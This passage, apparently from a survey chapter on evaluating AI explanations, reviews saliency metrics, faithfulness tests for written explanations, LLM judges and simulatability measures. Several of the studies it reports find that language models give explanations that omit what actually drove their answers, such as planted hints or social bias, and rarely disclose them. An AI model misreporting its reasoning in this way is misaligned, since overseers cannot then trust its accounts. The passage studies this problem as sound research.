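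LAX had the highest MSI on all three datasets with convolutional networks. On the digits it scored 0.582, while the best of five Grad-CAM variants scored 0.128. On photographs of birds it scored 0.180 against −0.019, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 0.007 against −0.206. LAX should win on this metric because it is trained to find a small mask from which the model predicts well, which is what MSI rewards. These results are therefore little evidence of whether MSI is a good metric.

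On CIFAR-10, LAX's base score was 0.345, lower than that of four of its five rivals, including the original Grad-CAM at 0.374. LAX came first only because its masks covered 34% of the picture on average, compared with 60% for Grad-CAM. It also did much worse on deletion, at 0.581 against 0.384. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the pictures contain several informative regions. They may be right, but a mask that misses important evidence would produce the same pattern.

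Møller and colleagues did something similar with the older metrics. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a network to produce heatmaps with the largest possible area under the insertion curve. Computing the whole curve at every training step would take too long, so each step picks a random number $k$, keeps the top $k$ pixels and checks how well they preserve the model's output. Møller and colleagues openly assume that a good curve is worth having. Ra-NEM scores well on insertion and deletion, as expected, but they also report good results on tests it was not trained for. Its maps change little when the picture changes slightly, and they do change when the model's parameters are randomized. The second result is better evidence that the maps depend on the model than a high insertion score, which Ra-NEM was trained to achieve.

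## Testing whether a written explanation reflects the model

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* that tests for heatmaps do not carry over to textual explanations, because a textual explanation is not part of the input. A tester can cover part of a picture or delete words from an input text. But the sentence "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", which explained why two descriptions of a dog contradict each other, appears in neither description, so a tester cannot delete it from them.

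Researchers test whether a written explanation reflects the model by editing the input and checking whether the explanation changes along with the answer. They also turn the explanation into a new input, or compare which parts of the input influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation.

### Inserting a word that changes the answer

In one example from Atanasova and colleagues, a model had to compare two sentences. The first describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the model changed its answer to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. Its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person." This explanation doesn't mention "blue", even though adding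 that word changed the answer, so it counts as unfaithful under this test.

To find such words, the researchers trained a second language model as an editor, which tried four candidates at each of four random positions in the input. For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. For one model on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, the editor's insertions changed the model's answer to 53.8% of the questions. The explanation left out the inserted words in 86.2% of those cases, or 46.4% of all questions. Including the random insertions raised that share of all questions to 59.0%. Across three datasets and four types of model, the combined share ranged from 31% to 59%.

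Atanasova and colleagues stress that these totals are not the share of explanations that are unfaithful. A case counts as a failure if any one attempt fails, so the total tends to rise with the number of attempts. If each insertion independently had a 3% chance of changing the answer without being mentioned in the explanation, 39% of cases would fail after 16 attempts and 62% after 32, even though the model is the same. A later version of the test, in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each case.

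The inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues assumed this is rare but did not check.

An explanation can pass simply by repeating the whole input, since it then mentions every inserted word. Siegel and colleagues dealt with this by also counting the insertions that leave the answer unchanged. Their score is the correlation, over a whole dataset, between *influence* (whether the word changed the answer) and *mention* (whether the explanation includes it). Suppose 100 insertions give these counts:

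| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 12 | 8 |
| Answer stays the same | 24 | 56 |

The correlation is

$$\frac{12\cdot 56 - 8\cdot 24}{\sqrt{20\cdot 80\cdot 36\cdot 64}} = 0.25$$

The explanations mention influential words 60% of the time and other words 30% of the time, but the link between influence and mention is weak. Repeating everything doesn't raise a model's score, because its mentions then don't vary. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this idea in training by rewarding a model for mentioning an inserted word exactly when the word changed its answer. That should improve the score, though a model could learn to report inserted words without getting better at reporting other influences.

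### Turning the explanation into an input

The second test from Atanasova and colleagues is closer to sufficiency, the removal score that keeps only the rationale. If the stated reasons led to the answer, the model should give the same answer when it sees only those reasons. In one case, a model labeled a pair of sentences "neutral" and explained that "just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this explanation into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat." The model now said that the second sentence follows from the first, and explained that one rephrases the other.

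This works only where explanations have a regular form. Many explanations in e-SNLI follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", from which a program can extract X and Y, but the program could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs. Explanations failed in 17% to 24% of the rebuilt cases, or 8% to 10% of all cases. In ComVE, where a model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, the explanation can replace the sensible sentence, and the failure rate was 23% to 40%. For CoS-E, the researchers found no way to build the new inputs.

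They also expected to learn which design gives the most faithful explanations. Their models differed in whether they chose a label before explaining it, and in whether they used one network or two for labelling and explaining. No design was consistently best, which counts against the idea that generating the reasons first makes them faithful.

### Planting a hint

An inserted word can have unforeseen effects. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) instead used hints meant to push a model towards a particular answer. In one version, the user suggests that the answer is (A). In another, the correct option is (A) in every solved example in the prompt. The model then writes out its reasoning and answers. The reasoning fails the test if the hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. The hints lowered accuracy by up to 36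 percentage points, and the models almost never mentioned them.

Researchers at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that when the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

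Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognize the hint and so shouldn't be expected to report it. This is a fair defense against a charge of dishonesty, but the explanation still omits something that changed the answer. The test's main limit is that it covers only the influence the tester planted, so a model that discloses the hint may still misreport everything else that shaped its answer.

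When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning is part of the input for the answer, so a tester can change or delete it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, replaced it with dots, or added a mistake. They took an unchanged answer after these edits as a sign that the model had not used the reasoning. They also paraphrased the reasoning, which should not change the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model that can answer without the written steps will ignore a mistake in them, even if the original steps described its method correctly. This objection has become stronger as recent models solve more problems without written reasoning.

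### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank wanted a measure that needs no edits designed to change the answer. Their CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the answer, and then how much it contributes to each word of the explanation. Let $\phi_j^t$ be the Shapley value of input token $j$ for output token $t$. The method scales the values for each output token, averages them over the $T$ tokens of the output, and compares the two resulting lists by cosine similarity:

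$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t, \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\big(c^{\text{answer}},\, c^{\text{explanation}}\big)$$

A score of 1 means that both outputs depend on the parts of the input in the same proportions, a score of 0 means that the proportions are unrelated, and a score of −1 means that they are opposite. In the surfing photograph, suppose the water, the sky and the board contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answer "surfing", but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the explanation about the board. The score is 0.18/0.54, or about 0.33.

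Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues published a forerunner of this idea in 2021. They added noise to a model's input and checked whether its answers and explanations got worse at the same noise level, and whether the same input features mattered for both. The explanations passed, but Parcalabescu and Frank consider the thresholds too loose for this to mean much.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests alongside CC-SHAP on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI cases that passed for three of the models.

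| Test | LLaMA 2-7b | LLaMA 2-7b-chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Biasing hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Reasoning cut short | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Mistake added to the reasoning | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Reasoning paraphrased | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2's results show how much the outcome can depend on the rules of the test. Its answers hardly change after edits, so it passes whenever the answer should stay the same and fails whenever it should change. The LLaMA models did worse than chance on the task when they answered before explaining (23% and 21% correct, against 33%), so some of the disagreement may come from models that could not do the task.

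CC-SHAP scores for explanations written after the answer were close to zero on e-SNLI, between −0.11 and 0.18. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base models, and model size made no clear difference. CC-SHAP results were much more stable across repeated runs than those of the edit tests, but each example takes about four minutes to compute.

Parcalabescu and Frank regard similar input contributions to the answer and the explanation as necessary for faithfulness. This is debatable, since a model may need different parts of the input to phrase a reason than to reach the answer. A high score is also not sufficient for faithfulness, because CC-SHAP ignores the explanation's meaning. For example, "because there is a board" and "because there is no board" could depend on the same pixels in the same proportions.

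### Estimating the effect of a concept

Explanations usually refer to concepts such as a person's age or experience rather than to single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore edited whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

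The test compares two numbers for each concept $C$ in a question $x$. The *causal effect* measures how much the probabilities of the answers $Y$ change when an edit gives the concept another value $c'$, averaged over the possible values:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. For the gender swap, it is $0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$. The second number, the *explanation-implied effect*, is how often the explanations present the concept as an influence. For gender, it is 0. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question.

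An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, finds the concepts, writes the edited questions and judges which concepts an explanation cites. Because questions contain few concepts, a statistical model pools information from similar ones.

Turpin and colleagues adapted a set of test questions on social bias. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the rich man checks the oven. The question is who is generally incompetent.

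| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 and GPT-4o −0.34. The models almost always answered "undetermined", and both GPT models gave the ambiguity of the question as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models decline when a question mentions social identity, a reason their explanations leave out.

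On the full set of 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The ranking is uncertain because the intervals overlap widely (on the first set, 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). The detailed results are more useful than these overall scores. Although GPT-3.5 scored highest, its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's, which may be the more harmful fault. On a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, Claude's explanations never cited her mental state on arrival, the factor with the largest effect (0.32), but always cited her vital signs, which had a small effect (0.07).

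### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, while the tests compare its outputs, or at most how the outputs depend on the input. A model could produce its answers and explanations by separate processes that happen to agree, or it could even have learned to appear consistent while something else determined its answers. In their view, the tests measure *self-consistency*, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They extend the objection to later work, including that of Siegel and colleagues and Matton and colleagues.

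Experiments on inputs and outputs can show that an explanation is wrong, although they cannot confirm that it describes the steps of the model's computation. Swapping the genders of the two nurses showed that gender influenced the answer, and nobody had to inspect the network to learn this. An explanation that claims to list the main influences but leaves out gender is therefore wrong.

Another approach is to test the metrics on models whose reasons are known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives one copy of a model the false information that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy that London is. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so a good metric should prefer the explanation that cites Berlin for the first copy. All seven metrics tested, including CC-SHAP and metrics that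 insert words or corrupt the model's reasoning, often did no better than chance. Metrics with continuous scores did better than those that only pass or fail a case. In the main experiments the false information was part of the prompt, so treating the reason as known assumes that the model used that information.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the more practical problem that language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Even asking for an explanation can make the answers less accurate. If a harmless rewording changes 10% of the answers, a tester who inserts a word and sees 12% of them change has learned little about that word. The paper criticizes evaluations for rarely measuring this sensitivity separately.

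### Two metrics for the same explanation

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues studied explanations as an aid to in-context learning, which means putting a few solved examples into a prompt for a model to follow. They added explanations to six such examples and measured the accuracy of four models on six benchmarks. The explanations came from people, other language models, or the tested model itself. The researchers used two faithfulness metrics to choose among the model's own explanations.

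The first metric averages three scores between 0 and 1:

- The model writes at least five questions based on the explanation and judges how many of them the explanation answers.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support another answer and then answers the original question with the new version in view. The score is 1 if its answer changes.
- The model names the five words that mattered most. With all five removed, it must reply that the information is insufficient, or the score is 0. If it does, the score is the share of times it gives that reply when only one of the words is missing.

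An explanation counts as faithful if its average reaches the 75th percentile for the dataset. For the second metric, the model edits the explanation once, changing as little as possible, so that it supports a specific different answer. The model then answers the question using the edited explanation, and the original passes only if the model now gives that different answer.

On ECQA, a set of 310 commonsense questions, the two metrics disagreed about 48.3% of the explanations on average, from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-70B. In about two thirds of these disagreements, the explanation passed the first metric and failed the second. Across all six benchmarks, the metrics disagreed about 50.4% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two fair coin tosses.

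The disagreement is surprising at first because the second metric closely resembles one part of the first. Two invented explanations show how it arises, assuming a cut-off of 0.6.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answers | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Answer changes after the rewrite | 0 | 1 |
| Important words | 0.8 | 0 |
| First metric | 0.60, pass | 0.53, fail |
| Second metric | fail | pass |

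Explanation A is clear, and the model has difficulty answering without its important words, so it passes the first metric even though the model keeps its answer when the explanation argues for another. Keeping the answer is often sensible, because a model that can already answer a commonsense question correctly need not follow a doctored explanation. Explanation B can steer the model to another answer, so it passes the second metric even though the model still answers confidently without the important words.

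The cut-off adds to the disagreement. Dhaini and colleagues describe it as selecting the top quarter of explanations, but on ECQA, 34% already passed the first metric and failed the second. Many scores must have tied at the cut-off, and all the tied explanations counted as faithful.

Both metrics measure how the model responds to the explanation as a text. This matters for prompting but is quite different from faithfulness, since neither metric changes the question to check what the original answer depended on. When a model had answered a question wrongly, the researchers had it write a new explanation for the correct answer. That explanation cannot describe how the model reached its original answer.

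Choosing the best-scoring explanations raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average with either metric. On ECQA, the explanations that scored lowest on the second metric helped more than those that scored highest. With randomly chosen examples, accuracy on ECQA was 75.3% with the model's own explanations, 77.3% with human ones, 79.9% with ones by GPT-4o-mini and 79.1% with none. Explanations can be useful without being faithful, since most of the tested models did not write the most useful ones.

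A model's own explanations can also conflict with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models rated the importance of each feature and described what change would reverse their decision. The two kinds of explanation agreed only to a limited extent, and their faithfulness was fairly weak. Methods that test the model from outside were considerably more reliable, but cost much more to run.

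### Explanations of answers about pictures

The first tests for pictures compared attributions. Jialin Wu and Raymond Mooney used Grad-CAM to find which visual features mattered for a VQA system's answer and which mattered for its explanation, then computed the cosine similarity of the two. *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a 2022 master's thesis that appeared online in 2023, extended this comparison to the words of the question as well as the picture, using integrated gradients instead of Grad-CAM. It also adapted the sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics to textual explanations.

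The test of the measures compared versions of e-UG that should differ in faithfulness. The standard explaining module receives the question and the predicted answer directly, so it can write a likely reason without using what the answering module found in the picture. Removing these inputs should make the explanations more faithful. The similarity score rose as expected for the text in e-SNLI-VE, but not for the pictures, or for either in VQA-X. The other two measures did not always agree with it. Either the changes did not have the intended effect or the measures failed to detect it, and the experiment could not show which.

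Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied CC-SHAP to four vision-language models with seven billion parameters each. They also added up the absolute Shapley values for the text and for the picture. When the models answered VQA questions, the text accounted for 85% to 97% of the total. A large share for the text is to be expected even from a model that uses the picture, because it can't answer without the question. When the models explained their answers, the text's share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points. The models therefore relied more on the picture when explaining an answer than when giving it, much as PJ-X's explaining module attended to sensible regions that its answering module had not.

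The edit tests worked poorly when these models answered in their own words, with results of either 0% or 100%. In one case, a model said a horse was "on the sidewalk", then said it was at a "city intersection" after an irrelevant insertion. Parcalabescu and Frank note that even a person cannot tell whether the model meant the same place both times.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test that edits the evidence an explanation cites. If a model identifies an object as a tennis racket and its explanation cites the strings, an image editor replaces the strings with a solid surface. The model then answers the same question about the edited picture. Another language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit that picture, and a case passes only if both do.

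The test allows for redundant evidence. If a model recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield, it can still answer "car" after the headlights are removed and pass, as long as its explanation no longer cites them. A program also compares the original and edited pictures to check that the edit stayed within the target area. Its limits are generous, since only 10% of the target area has to change and up to 30% of the rest of the picture may change too.

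Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 picture-question pairs about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Average scores ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 would mean that every case passed. After a single edit to the picture, every model's explanations fitted the new picture less often than its answers did. The choice of judge affected the scores somewhat, with Gemini scoring 0.60 or 0.61 under one judge and 0.53 or 0.54 under another.

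The result does not mean that about half of all stated reasons are false, because the researchers chose cases sensitive to such edits and a model can fail for more than one reason. A model that still mentions strings on the solid racket may never have used the strings, or it may have used them in the first picture and misperceived the second, in which case its original explanation was faithful. Ding and colleagues therefore treat a failure as evidence of a gap between explanation and behavior, and a pass only as a sign that these edits revealed no gap.

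## Scoring explanations by what readers make of them

People read explanations for a purpose, so researchers also score explanations by their effect on a reader. They may ask the reader to rate the explanation, or to use it to predict the model's output or make a decision. The reader can be a person or a language model standing in for one.

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers "yes" and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, so it should get a good rating. It may also help a traveler decide whether to look for a BLT there. But a reader who used it to predict GPT-4's answer about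 pork belly would be wrong, because GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find in Casablanca.

### Language models as judges

A rating measures plausibility. *e-ViL* used three human annotators to rate each explanation, which is expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge. The model is given a list of criteria and either scores one explanation or picks the better of two.

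Such judges have known biases. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges often favored whichever answer came first. GPT-4, the most consistent judge they tested, gave the same verdict in both orders only about two thirds of the time. When the researchers lengthened answers without adding information, Claude and GPT-3.5 chose the longer version more than 90% of the time. Judges may also favor text from their own model family, though the early evidence was thin. Showing each pair in both orders reduces the bias toward the first answer but not the preference for longer ones.

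In their May 2026 study of image classification, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had GPT-5-thinking-mini score each explanation separately from 1 to 5, which avoids the order problem. Three researchers also scored 192 of the explanations by hand. The judge always saw the picture the model had classified, but not the labeled examples from the model's prompt. To test whether the missing examples mattered, the team ran a second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, with and without them. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores.

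| Criterion | What the judge checks | GPT judge and people | Qwen judge with and without examples | GPT and Qwen judges, both without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual groundedness | Mentions everything relevant in the picture | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Hallucination-free | Claims only what is visible | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Concept counting | Gets numbers right, such as petals | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
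| Comprehensibility | Is easy to read | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Conciseness | Contains nothing superfluous | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Specificity | Gives precise details | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Local discriminativeness | Names features that set the class apart from the other options | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Instruction following | Keeps to the required format | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Logical coherence | Forms a valid argument | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

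The two judges differed most on concept counting, where they hardly agreed even on the ranking. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues advise caution with that criterion, which their human annotators also found hard to apply.

The researchers conclude that groundedness and freedom from hallucination depend on seeing the example pictures, because those scores changed noticeably when the examples were added. The table doesn't support this well, since conciseness and instruction following changed even more, although extra pictures should affect neither. They attribute this to the explanations in description logic, which are hard to score. But without those explanations, the correlation for conciseness rises only to 0.37, and the one for instruction following falls to 0.30. The researchers did not run the judge twice on identical inputs, so some or most of the change could be noise. Even a little noise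 can change the ranking on criteria where nearly every explanation scores close to 5.

Explanations that scored higher for local discriminativeness more often accompanied correct answers, with a correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 in every format except description logic. This correlation could arise even if the criterion does not measure the model's reasoning, because the judge sees the picture and the predicted label, and the picture will usually offer few features that support a wrong label. All nine criteria compare the explanation with the picture, the instructions or ordinary standards of writing, so even a perfect judge would be rating the explanation as a justification of the answer rather than as an account of how the model reached it.

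### ExCritique

A single score also gives little idea of what is wrong with an explanation. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, who wanted to see how a score came about. One of them explained, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it", which leaves the score little chance to correct that judgment. ExCritique is a visual interface for browsing thousands of explanations of VQA answers, with three scores between 0 and 1 for each:

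- *Concept attribution* starts from the picture. A language model lists up to seven visible facts that bear on the question, and the score is the share of them that the explanation mentions.
- *Visual fidelity* starts from the explanation. A language model turns its claims about the picture into questions, and the score is the share that a model looking at the picture answers with "yes".
- *Contrastiveness* measures whether the explanation supports the predicted answer more than the alternatives. A program masks the answer options in the text. Another model then estimates the probability $p_a$ that the masked text implies each answer $a$, and the score for the predicted answer $\hat{y}$ is $p_{\hat{y}} / \sum_a p_a$.

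The last two come from *Believing without Seeing*, and Hossain and colleagues added the first to catch omissions. The scores can differ widely, as in these three cases, in all of which the model answered wrongly:

| Model's answer | Correct answer | Concept attribution | Visual fidelity | Contrastiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cow and a sheep have a symbiotic relationship | Competitive | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.479 |
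| A shirt is white | Black | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two solutions have the same concentration | One is more concentrated | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The explanation about the cow and the sheep gets full marks for concept attribution because it mentions both animals, although their presence does not show how they relate. Its visual fidelity is low partly because a photograph cannot confirm claims about how two species relate. The text implied "competitive" with a probability of 0.995 and "symbiotic" with 0.915, so its contrastiveness score is $0.915/(0.995 + 0.915) \approx 0.479$. This is the most useful of the three scores because the explanation supports both answers.

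Contrastiveness is harder to interpret for the shirt, because masking the answer options removes the color words, which are the only evidence that could decide between white and black. A correct explanation of a correct answer would lose them too. The perfect contrastiveness in the third case is consistent with what the score measures, which is how clearly the explanation supports the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

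Sixteen people with experience in machine learning looked for faulty explanations and questionable scores, spending ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-like version. They flagged an average of 2.44 cases with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet-like version. Nobody checked whether the flagged cases were real errors, so the result shows only that ExCritique helped people find more cases to object to.

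Some of them objected to the scores because they found the listed concepts vague or irrelevant, and one wanted important concepts to count for more. Another pointed out that a commonsense question may need a reason that is not visible in the picture, and such a reason cannot raise the concept attribution score. Three found some of the questions used to score visual fidelity uninformative. Five came across cases where masking left almost nothing from which to compute contrastiveness.

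### Predicting the output, and giving it away

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a reader predict what the model outputs. The simplest measure is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. In one test of this kind, students used structured attention graphs to predict a network's labels for partly covered pictures.

Textual explanations can pass such a test too easily by giving away the answer, as in PJ-X's guessing test. The sentence "the answer is B because B fits best" gives no reason, yet it would let any reader predict the output.

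Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They trained a language model, T5, as a *simulator* that predicts another model's output $\hat{y}$. It makes three predictions for each case, one from the input $x$ and the explanation $\hat{e}$ together, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking ($k = 1$), and otherwise as not leaking ($k = 0$). Let $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \mid \cdot]$ be 1 if the prediction from the given information is right and 0 if it is wrong. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the average gain within each group, averaged over the two groups:

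$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| | Leaking | Not leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 80 | 20 |
| Right from the input alone | 60 | 12 |
| Right from input and explanation | 76 | 10 |
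| Average gain | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Overall, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 72% to 86%. The LAS is only 0.05, or five percentage points, because it gives the 80 explanations that give away the answer the same total weight as the rest, which are slightly misleading.

The LAS correction can reverse a ranking of explanations. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of the outputs when given explanations that a model wrote after answering, and 90.1% when given explanations written by people. But the LAS was −1.3 points for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones. BLEU did not correlate with LAS.

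Hase and colleagues stress that leaking is not a fault in itself. "She has a big smile on her face" gives away the answer "happy" because it is a good reason for it. By the simulator's estimate, 85% of the human explanations for the commonsense questions leak, and 97% of those in e-SNLI do. LAS doesn't penalize explanations for leaking, but on e-SNLI the 3% that don't leak determine half of the score.

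The researchers also collected 902 ratings of explanations from online workers. The ratings did not track LAS scores. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the output, ahead of whether it helped the simulator get the output right. This may be because good reasons tend to point to their answers, but an explanation might also earn a good rating by restating the answer.

### Predicting answers to other questions

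Leakage is much less of a problem if the reader has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen and colleagues call this *counterfactual simulatability*. Language models write questions related to an explanation, such as the one about pork belly. A reader then decides which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. Let $C^*$ be the set of questions for which it implies one, $h(x')$ the answer that the reader infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. With $\alpha$ as a measure of similarity between two questions,

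$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbb{1}\big[h(x') = o_{x'}\big], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over pairs in } C^*$$

If an explanation implies answers to four of five questions, and the model answers three of those four as expected, the explanation's precision is 0.75. Generality is higher for explanations that apply to more varied questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork", but its precision would be low if the model's answers did not match it.

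On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 83.9% when it answered first and 81.1% when it reasoned first. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way, and guessing would give 50%. Explanations that sounded reasonable still misled readers on roughly one question in five. As a check, Chen and colleagues had models generate explanations for the answer they had not given, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

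Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with a rank correlation of 0.02. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more precise. They rule out noise as the cause of the low correlation because agreement among raters was much higher, at 0.38. But the precision scores are also noisy, since each is based on only a few questions, and this pulls the correlation towards zero. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.02, though nothing suggests that ratings could replace the precision test.

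Precision alone does not show whether the explanation helped, since a reader might have predicted the same answers without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation, and found that explanations helped both people and language models predict more accurately. The gain depended on the follow-up questions. Replacing a key term with a related one often gave the largest gain for a weaker language model, while changing "all" to "some" worked better for a stronger one. It made little difference whether the model had explained itself before or after answering.

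The wording of an explanation seems to matter less than its content. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, having a language model rewrite the most important piece of evidence in more fluent prose barely improved predictions. Quoting the most important sentence from the source text in a fixed template helped much more.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Most of these studies use language models as readers, or simulators, because people are slow and expensive. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that simulators can often predict a classifier's labels without explanations. The simulators predicted how a classifier had labeled short texts, such as whether it had labeled a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so always giving the correct label would score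 0.5. Simulators that were given the class names but no other information about the classifier still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must therefore have given the same wrong label as the classifier in at least 40% of the cases it got wrong (0.2 of the remaining 0.5).

Explanations added little to this. One method described the class "dentist" with terms such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another gave "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. The explanations helped more on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

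An earlier remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a trivial explanation that only names the predicted class. It beat all the other methods of its kind because the simulator could learn from it that "Class_0" means "surgeon", although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including such an explanation in every comparison, because any method that cannot beat it may get its score from leakage.

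### Doctors reading chest X-rays

A reader may predict a model's behaviour well and still use its advice poorly. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested decisions directly with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

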